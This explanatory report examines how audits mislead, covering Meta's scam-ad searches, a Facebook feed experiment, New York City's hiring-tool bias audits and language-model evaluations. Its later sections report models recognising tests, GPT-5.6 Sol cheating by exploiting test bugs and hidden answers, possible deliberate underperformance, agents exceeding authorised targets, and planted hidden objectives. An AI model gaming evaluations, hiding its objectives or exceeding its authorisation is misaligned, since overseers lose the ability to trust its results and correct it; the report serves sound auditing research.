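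The Reuters report contains no such comparison for Japan. Stone's 50% figure is useful because user reports don't depend on what regulators search for. But it is Meta's own global figure, covers a later period and does not isolate the effect in Japan. The number of ads found in searches is also a poor measure of how many scams people see. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, published in November 2025, cites an internal Meta estimate that the company shows users 15 billion scam ads a day. That figure counts every showing of an ad worldwide, so it can't be compared directly with the fewer than 100 ads from Japan.

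Taiwan instead required platforms to verify all advertisers. Its digital ministry says that investment scam ads fell by 96% and impersonation scam ads by 94%. Taiwan also scanned ads with its own AI system and set up a portal for reporting fraud, so verification was not the only cause. In its own tests in markets with compulsory verification, Meta found that the requirement immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%. It also found that its systems showed ads blocked in Taiwan more often to users in other countries. A regulator who measured scams only in her own country would therefore count harm moved to other countries as part of the improvement.

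The documents are unusually direct evidence of intent, because staff wrote that they wanted to keep problematic ads from regulators. But the deletions count as gaming only if they also improved the search results more than they improved the platform. That seems likely, because Meta chose the terms by what people searched for in the library, not by how many users saw the ads. However, nobody outside the company can calculate the difference from the published figures.

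At the end of 2025, officials were scrutinising Meta's handling of scam ads more generally. The European Commission had sent Meta a formal request for information and said it had doubts about the company's compliance. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands had sued Meta for allegedly exposing users to fraud and profiting from it, and Meta disputed the allegations. Neither action was a finding about the Ad Library searches.

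### The Facebook feed experiment

A test can also mislead when nobody has tried to influence the result. In early 2020, Meta and a group of outside academics began a project on how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the company did not pay the academics and could not restrict their findings. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project, gives a more qualified account in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He said the academics controlled the research design and the interpretation of the results, but Meta could refuse at certain points.

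In one experiment, led by Andrew Guess of Princeton University, randomly chosen Facebook users saw the newest posts first. The control group kept the usual feed, in which an algorithm chooses and orders the posts. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and the journal Science published the results in July 2023. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Guess and his co-authors concluded that social media algorithms may not be the root cause of rising political polarisation. Clegg cited this and three other studies from the project as part of a body of research with little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation.

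In a 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that the control group had not seen the usual feed. Around the 2020 election, Meta introduced 63 temporary emergency measures, known as "break-glass" measures, to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The 2023 paper did not report them. Using a separate Meta dataset on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to untrustworthy news sources fell by about 24% between election day, 3 November, and 8 March 2021. They argue that the emergency measures may therefore account for a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

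The size of the effect can be roughly estimated, though this calculation is not in the letter, by assuming that the measures cut the share of untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% and did not affect the chronological feed. If they were in force throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, since 0.591 / 0.76 is about 0.78. If they applied only from 3 November, or 51 of the 91 days, the difference would have been about 32%. Either way, the algorithm would still have reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources, but by less than the published figure.

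The calculation combines two different measures. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets for factual accuracy, while the 2023 study, as they describe it, counted all posts by users with at least two reports against them. They also compared figures over time, so other events after the election could have contributed to the fall. They note that a surge in election misinformation could instead have hidden part of it. An earlier study by Bandy and Diakopoulos found little effect from one of the emergency measures, meant to make credible news sources more visible. Bagchi and colleagues consider their figures consistent with that study. It reported a fall after the election in total referrals to both high- and low-quality sources, whereas they measured average views per news item, which fell for low-quality sources.

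The team behind the 2023 study stood by its conclusions. In a reply reported in Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the researchers said they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook used at the time, and that readers should not extend the result to other periods. The paper had already warned that a different ranking system might produce different results. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Wagner agreed that the company had announced the changes publicly, but said the researchers had not discussed them much among themselves. Holden Thorp, the editor in chief of Science, said no correction was warranted, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. He still published an editorial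 so that people who cited the paper would know of the concerns.

### What the emergency measures changed

Only some of the 63 measures have been described publicly. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes 12 of them from a leaked memo that he helped write for the congressional committee investigating the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. One reduced the visibility of news publishers with low quality scores. Another reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the software's confidence that it was hate speech or incitement, so if the software was 40% confident, Facebook cut distribution by 40%. On 30 November 2020, Facebook withdrew a similar measure against posts that mentioned voter fraud, and in early December it withdrew the one against hate speech and incitement. The control group's feed therefore changed more than once during the experiment,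 and the published result averages over several versions of it.

*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same project, suggests how unusual the period was. The researchers analysed about a billion posts that US adults had shared. Among posts shared at least 100 times, the number that fact-checkers had rated false fell by about 90% between 1 July and 1 December 2020, compared with about 30% for all posts shared that often. The researchers date the first period of intensive emergency measures from 9 October to 10 December, which covers about two-thirds of the feed experiment. But the decline began earlier, so those measures cannot explain all of it, and the researchers suspect that other changes, which Facebook never documented, contributed.

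They also report that, as far as they can tell, Facebook did not significantly change how it ranked the feed during the election. They classify the emergency measures as content moderation, which includes deleting and labelling posts. The distinction matters for the critique because deleting a post removes it from both feeds, whereas lowering its ranking affects only the algorithmic one. Jackson's account includes several measures that lowered posts' ranking, which supports Bagchi and colleagues. Meta gave the congressional committee a full list of the measures with dates, which would help settle the question, but the list is not public. The academics on the project asked Meta for more details but did not receive them.

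### Unusual conditions without intent

Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could change its algorithm to look better if it knew researchers were studying it, but they do not show that Meta did so in 2020. The measures had an obvious purpose in a tense election and affected Facebook users far beyond the experiment, and the Wall Street Journal had reported on them that October. The study could thus accurately describe what people saw in late 2020 and still be a poor guide to what Facebook's algorithm does in an ordinary month.

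To check for gaming in Japan, an auditor would compare ads that people searched for with ads they did not, over the same period. To check how the emergency measures affected the Facebook experiment, an auditor would compare the study period with other periods. Hiding the auditor's questions could have made the Japanese test more reliable, but it would not have helped the Facebook study, because the emergency measures did not depend on who was in the study.

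The 2020 team registered its plans in advance, committing to a method before seeing the results, but platforms make no comparable commitment to keep their systems stable or to report changes. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes consistently and independent researchers to have access to data. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, agree that companies have too much power over data access, but reject the charge that the 2020 project gave Meta control over how researchers coded their variables. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* argues that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings harder to replicate, and cites the emergency measures as part of the same conflict of interest.

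Some researchers now run such experiments without the platform's help. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* describes a study by Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues of 4,965 active X users in the United States in 2023. The effects of the algorithmic feed persisted after people returned to a chronological one. This suggests another limit of the Facebook experiment, which could not determine whether the algorithm had already shaped users' views before the researchers switched it off. Science Media Centre Spain discusses another study, in which researchers used a browser plug-in to reorder posts on participants' own computers. Companies find it harder to prepare for studies that use these methods, but the researchers still measure whatever algorithm the platform is running and may not know when it changes.

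## New York City's yearly bias audit of hiring tools

In New York City, an employer can obtain a better audit result, or avoid an audit altogether, without falsifying answers or deleting anything. Local Law 144, passed in 2021, forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law lets employers decide whether their software needs an audit, and leaves them many of the choices that determine what the audit reports.

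### What the law requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the tools covered. These tools use machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or classify people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's. It applies even if the employer uses the tool only for early screening. Software that transcribes interviews is exempt, as is software that looks for people to invite to apply.

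The employer is responsible for making sure an audit has taken place. According to NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers for employers, the vendor that built the tool may arrange the audit but is not legally responsible for it. The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not keep a list of approved auditors.

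Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website. The summary gives the date, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and the results for each group. Applicants who live in the city must receive notice at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool. An employer can rely on an audit result for one year, although Facchini (2026) questions in *Auditing a Moving Target* whether it stays accurate that long. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

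### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group:

impact ratio = (selection rate of the group) / (selection rate of the most selected group)

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to a company, and its software selects 200 of the men and 150 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Men have the higher rate, so their ratio is 1. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two rates, 0.10. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

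Local Law 144 requires audits to calculate the ratio but sets no minimum for it, not even the 0.8 that US employment guidelines use as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. The company with a ratio of 0.75 may publish it and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Choosing what to measure

Some tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a disparity when an employer interviews only the highest scorers. If 250 of the 500 men and 250 of the 500 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and those are 65 men and 35 women, the selection rates are 0.13 and 0.07 and the ratio is 0.54.

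In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) at Holistic AI, a London company, argue that the rule's comparison of groups at the median cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution. An earlier draft of the rule compared groups' average scores, which they also consider unreliable.

The result also depends on which part of the hiring process the auditor examines. Cen and Alur point out that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process. Suppose the software passes 400 of 500 men and 380 of 500 women, and recruiters then hire 40 of those men and 20 of those women. The ratio for women is 0.95 for the software but 0.50 for the whole process. Both figures are correct, but an applicant who sees only the first would be badly misled about her chances compared with men's.

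### Choosing the data

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use. Employers that use the same tool may pool their records. In one of the rule's examples, an employer with three years of data, enough for an audit by itself, may use either an audit of its own records or a pooled audit to which it contributes.

Pooling data from several employers can hide a large difference at one of them. Suppose a second employer uses the same software on 2,000 men and 2,000 women and selects half of each. Together, the two employers select 1,200 of 2,500 men and 1,150 of 2,500 women, or 48% and 46%. The pooled impact ratio is 0.96, and the first employer may publish it even though its own ratio is 0.75. The summary has to disclose the source of the data, but the rule does not require separate results for each employer or require the employers to be hiring for the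 same type of job.

Pooling data also makes sense for employers with few applicants, because they learn very little from their own ratios. In one of the city's worked examples, some groups have only four applicants, so one person moves a group's scoring rate by 25 percentage points.

Employers may also limit the records to a region or period, and the DCWP says only that the audit should explain why. If the auditor decides there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, she may use test data instead. The city has not defined statistical significance, and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where they came from. It says it left the requirements open to allow flexibility in a rapidly developing field.

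The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's worked example of a CV-screening tool, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women, who are 17 of the 2,571 applicants whose sex and race are known. The auditor could therefore omit the lowest ratio in the table. This would not hide much from a careful reader, because the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate and justify the exclusion. However, omitting a small group that had the highest selection rate can also raise every other ratio, because each group's rate is divided by the highest one.

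The calculation excludes applicants who do not state their sex or race, because the city does not let auditors infer either. The summary must include the number excluded, which was 250 in the same example.

### Staying outside the law

An employer can avoid these calculations if its tool falls outside the definition. Suppose one company bases 50% of its decision on the software's score, while another gives the score 30% and a recruiter's opinion 40%. Even if both use identical software, only the first needs an audit, provided the second doesn't let the score overrule the other criteria. Wright and colleagues note that an applicant could therefore encounter the same tool at two employers and be protected by an audit at only one.

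The employer makes this judgement itself, and the law provides no formal way to challenge it. Outsiders would also find it hard to check, because the weight of a score depends on how recruiters use it. A recruiter who is supposed to treat the score as one factor among several may reject everyone at the bottom of the list.

The same freedom helps an employer that receives an unfavourable audit. It can stop using the tool, which is an improvement if the replacement is fairer. It can reduce the score's official weight until the law no longer covers the tool. And because it has to post only the most recent audit, it could commission another on different data and publish that one instead, which is plainly gaming. Reducing the weight is harder to classify, because the score then affects fewer decisions, at least on paper, but applicants lose the information about its bias.

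Publishing a poor ratio also carries a legal risk. Federal authorities have not offered protection from liability to employers that publish audits under a local law, so an honest employer may supply evidence for a discrimination claim against itself. An employer that decides its tool is not covered avoids this risk.

### What researchers and the state found

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

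These figures do not give the rate of compliance among employers that the law covers. The share of those employers that had posted the required audit where the students could find it could be anywhere from 5%, if all 391 used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 18 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell a violation from an exemption. An employer without a posted audit might use no such tool, consider its tool exempt, not know about the law or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have put the report somewhere hard to find, or be withholding it to limit its legal risk. The missing notices are even weaker evidence of a violation, because employers may send them by post or email.

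Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain this, since those with worse results could avoid publishing them. But the tools may also generally meet the threshold, because vendors have a strong incentive to design for it. The published reports are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Auditors could help by disclosing how many audits they completed and how many of those their clients published.

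For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked within the system, and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation where Groves works, could identify only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. This is close to the number the students found, but it is also a count of published audits, so it doesn't show how many employers should have had one.

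In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the main results. The DCWP had found one case of non-compliance in 32 posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential issues in the same audits. These were not confirmed violations, and one employer could account for several. Even so, such a large difference is strong evidence that the city's checks were inadequate. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, as its procedures required.

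The city also relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the DCWP. The department had received very few complaints, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports, and had not checked whether its system was picking them up. The small number is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. The DCWP also asks applicants who complain to give the name and type of the tool, which someone who never received the required notice is unlikely to know.

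### Whether a narrow rule was a reasonable start

The law's narrow rule has real advantages. Every auditor uses the same formula, and employers have to publish the underlying counts, so anyone can recalculate the ratios. The Comptroller's staff could check the city's work because employers had to post their audits on public websites. Wright and colleagues also acknowledge that regulators commonly let companies decide whether a rule applies to them, and that a city has little power over software vendors based elsewhere. If the aim was to create a market for auditors and try out methods, a small number of imperfect audits could be a reasonable first result.

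A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. That point defends individual employers better than it defends the law itself, because after two years of enforcement the city still could not say how many employers should have had an audit. The fixed formula makes a published audit easy to check, but only once an employer has decided that its tool is covered. The city could reduce this problem without complicating the formula, for example by requiring larger employers to declare whether they use software to assess applicants and, if they consider it exempt, to explain why. Investigators could then compare these declarations with what employers actually do.

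The DCWP has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to DLA Piper, it promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, use interviews and tool demonstrations in enforcement. Interviews with recruiters could be particularly useful, because a demonstration of the software would not show how much weight recruiters give its scores.

By November 2026 the department also had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Firms that sell compliance advice have an interest in emphasising the risk of enforcement,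 and a larger budget is not evidence that more employers are publishing audits.

Other US states have not copied the audit requirement. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use it for employment decisions. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but relies on notices to workers and applicants instead of bias audits. It also lets employers facing a discrimination claim present evidence of anti-bias testing, which gives them a reason to test their tools voluntarily.

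## AI models that recognise a test

A large language model can produce different results under audit than in normal use, even if nobody at the provider has interfered, because the input may show that it comes from a test. For example, the input may include an exam-style question or obviously fake data returned by a tool. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is.

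An auditor needs to distinguish between a model recognising a test, stating that it is in one, behaving differently because of it, and exploiting flaws in the scoring. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses the difference between the first three. A model could recognise every test and still treat the auditor exactly as it treats users, so proof that it recognised a test does not show that the audit's results are wrong. A model can also exploit a scoring flaw without stating anywhere that it is in a test.

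### Telling tests from real use

The simplest way to measure recognition is to show a model the transcript of an interaction and ask whether it came from a test. Joe Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model carried out tasks with tools. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

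Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts. They asked each model up to five questions per transcript and scored the transcript by the share of "test" answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model had the highest AUROC.

These figures depend partly on the choice of transcripts. Among the real-use transcripts, differences in which model wrote them explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when they should have explained none. All the models tended to rate Claude's transcripts as more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini models, mainly because of style.

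Li and colleagues treat a model's answer to a direct question as an upper limit on its ability to recognise a test, since a model that cannot identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

More realistic tests can make recognition harder. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They showed models one transcript from the simulation and one from the institute's own use of the tool. On ordinary programming tasks, the best model identified the simulation only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Models more easily spotted tests that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, a clue that a better simulation can't remove because it comes from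 the task.

Souly and colleagues argue that such a test can still be valid if the same request would look equally suspicious in real use, because the model's reaction is then a fair guide to how it would behave there. But they note that companies probably don't yet use models for many of these high-stakes tasks, so an auditor has little real use to compare the test with.

### What models state about tests

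Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Auditors often use a second model to search this text for remarks about being tested, and AI companies report the results in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. In the AISI study, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned first, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

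The rate at which models recognise tests can rise during training. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite an increase from 20% to 80% during the training of Sonnet 4.5. The tests differed, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

A model can mention being tested less often in its reasoning without recognising fewer tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. The rate of spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, while the rate at which the model identified tests when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded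 that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths.

Researchers therefore also look for recognition in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares activations for prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" with activations for matching prompts about an AI evaluator. It uses the average difference as a probe, which scores new prompts by how closely their activations resemble either group. In all six open models tested, the probe separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But it barely predicted which questions would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than with a random direction. The models may often recognise tests without mentioning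 them, or the probe may partly detect other differences between benchmark questions and ordinary messages.

To check such methods on a model whose recognition they could observe, Donnelly and colleagues trained one to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it treated a prompt as a test, and to leave testing out of its reasoning. They tried ten probes and two other families of methods on its activations, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear. When the instructions did not mention testing, the sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, but on only 5.0% of harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The experiment is therefore mostly about exam questions, while safety auditors care more about whether models recognise the harmful requests as tests.

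Companies reported similar difficulties in 2026. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude Sonnet 5 stated awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the models had significant awareness of being tested and did not always state it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated that model's awareness. It also objects that the models used as evaluators came largely from the same family and might share its assumptions.

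### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Suppose a model refuses 98% of the harmful requests it identifies as tests and 90% of the others. Recognising a test may make the model more likely to refuse, but the gap could appear even if recognition had no effect, because blatant requests may be easier both to identify as tests and to refuse. To measure the effect of recognition, the auditor has to keep the request the same and change only whether the model recognises it as a test.

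Researchers try to measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by editing the model's reasoning or by steering, which means strengthening or weakening an internal signal while the model runs. Donnelly and colleagues cite studies with mixed results. In 2025 work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often a model took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem found that the size and direction of the effect varied between models, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open models.

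Anthropic used steering to suppress evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the company reports that this led to modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful instructions, but had limited effects on other tests. The model may therefore be somewhat less safe in use than under audit. Anthropic suggests another explanation, that the model may recognise misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, which it would also do with real users.

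Steering can also damage a model. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering made one model return empty answers. A change in behaviour after steering is therefore not always caused by lower awareness. The experiments show that recognition can affect some models' behaviour, but they do not give auditors a standard way to correct audit results.

Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer. The model may behave worse if it treats actions in a simulation as having no consequences, and it may deliberately underperform on a test of its capabilities.

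Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model's frequent statements that it was being tested made the results unreliable. The decision was sensible because a clean result could have reflected good behaviour in general or only in tests, and the evaluator could not tell which.

OpenAI's results for Astra are ambiguous for the same reason. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0%. In the system card, OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable, and that readers should consider the results alongside the evaluation awareness findings. The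 improvement may be real, but a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could get the same score.

### Exploiting the scoring

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the software skills of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

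METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In some cases the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

Suppose a model solves three of ten long tasks within the rules, fails two and cheats on five. If the auditor counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 30%. If she counts it as success, the rate is 80%. If she discards those attempts, it is three out of five, or 60%. The first method assumes that the model could not have solved the five tasks honestly, and the second that it could. The third assumes that those tasks resemble the rest. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol varied even more:

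| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

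Exploitation doesn't always distort a result this much. In a revised system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic marked three more answers to a web research benchmark called BrowseComp as wrong because the model had reached them in unintended ways, which lowered the score only from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a version with several agents, Anthropic flagged 11 such answers, blocked the leaked information and ran the questions again. The system still answered eight correctly. Counting all 11 as failures would have understated its ability, so it is better to repeat the tasks without the flaw when the auditor has the resources.

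Auditors also need separate checks for exploitation and for stated awareness of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes tests in which models exploited the scoring but very rarely mentioned that they might be in a test. Searching the reasoning for such remarks would have missed most of these cases, so auditors have to examine what the model did. They also have to consider the wording of their own instructions, which METR believes can affect how often models cheat.

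### Searching for a planted objective

An auditor who finds no fault in a model needs to know whether her methods would have found one. Auditing games test this by having one team train a model with a known fault and other teams try to discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a planted objective, and three found it. The teams differed in access and perhaps in skill, so four results are too few to establish how much the access mattered.

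Unlike people, software can play the same game again without already knowing the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that solved the game by Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts, often fixing on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success. However, Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the agent may do worse on unfamiliar models.

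A second Anthropic agent held many conversations with test models and found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also produced many transcripts that were only possibly concerning, and a person had to review them.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent on 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, using two training methods for each, then trained the models not to confess using two further methods. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which needed only black-box access, raised the rate to 58.0% by using another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that examined or changed the model's internals helped with some of the easier models, but one of these tools reduced the overall rate to 22.3%.

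These success rates are generous because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. They also do not show how often it would flag a harmless model as harmful. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) accounts for such false alarms. Its agent looked for models that someone had deliberately trained further to make them harmful. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it detected 1.4% of them by questioning the models and 56.2% with all its tools, which included access to the training data. With one tool fewer, detection fell to 4.2%, so it is hard to judge the value of each tool from these figures.

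### How much access auditors need

Casper and colleagues, who want auditors to have more than black-box access, point out that querying a model can reveal a fault but cannot prove that there are no others. Queries also do not let an auditor study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can fix just the answers they check, as the bank did when it changed two.

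Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, she can only compare the model's answers. If she can also inspect its internals, she can look there for a detectable difference between conservative and liberal users. If she finds none, she has stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to users' politics.

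Cen and Alur point out that black-box audits work with any type of model and carry fewer risks than wider access. *AuditBench* gives some support to this approach, since its best tools did not need access to a model's internals. But Sheshadri and colleagues also found that their agent often underused its tools or failed to draw conclusions from the results, so a skilled person might do better with the same access. The failed probes in Donnelly and colleagues' study are a more serious warning, because they suggest that even an auditor with full access could not reliably tell when a model had recognised a test.

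Wider access still helps an auditor find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. An auditor who can only query the model can make her tests more realistic and see whether the results change, but she cannot suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested and repeat the same test. She may not see the model's reasoning either. AISI had the full reasoning of the Anthropic models in its study, but not of GPT-5.

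The main drawback is that leaks could expose trade secrets or let criminals misuse a stolen model. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that lets auditors run their tools on a model without copying it. Auditors could first develop these tools on a mock version. Such an interface is hard to design because some internal data might let an attacker reconstruct the model.

Auditors could instead work on the company's premises, as outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to do. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors to nuclear sites, and financial auditors work under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues believe such safeguards could reduce the risk to about the level posed by the company's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. They also expect developers to have strong incentives to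 restrict access unless the law requires them to provide it.

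## The same language models audited again after thirteen months

New York City accepts a bias audit for one year, during which a provider may change or withdraw the audited model. For a November 2026 preprint, Facchini, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, ran the same fairness audit three times between September 2025 and October 2026 to test how well its results last.

### The investment test

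The audit simulated a venture capital fund that uses a language model to screen startups. Each prompt described a young company and its founder, then asked whether to invest and how many euros. In the basic version, the company sold a language-learning tool. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied.

Facchini combined six universities with 36 names, which covered men and women of six origins. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua counted as elite, while Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology served as the comparison. Each run collected 25 answers from one model for each of the 216 combinations, or 5,400 answers. The three rounds produced 248,400 answers from models by OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic.

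The main result is the elite premium, the extra money a model gives to founders from elite universities. Facchini does not call the premium unfair, because a degree is not a protected characteristic and investors may have sound reasons to value one. Facchini wanted to find out how long a measurement of the premium stays accurate.

The first round covered four models. By the second round, Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411. Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek-V3.1 for the first round, had removed it from the service used for the audit. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still ran under the same name, which includes the date 2025-04-14 to mark a fixed version.

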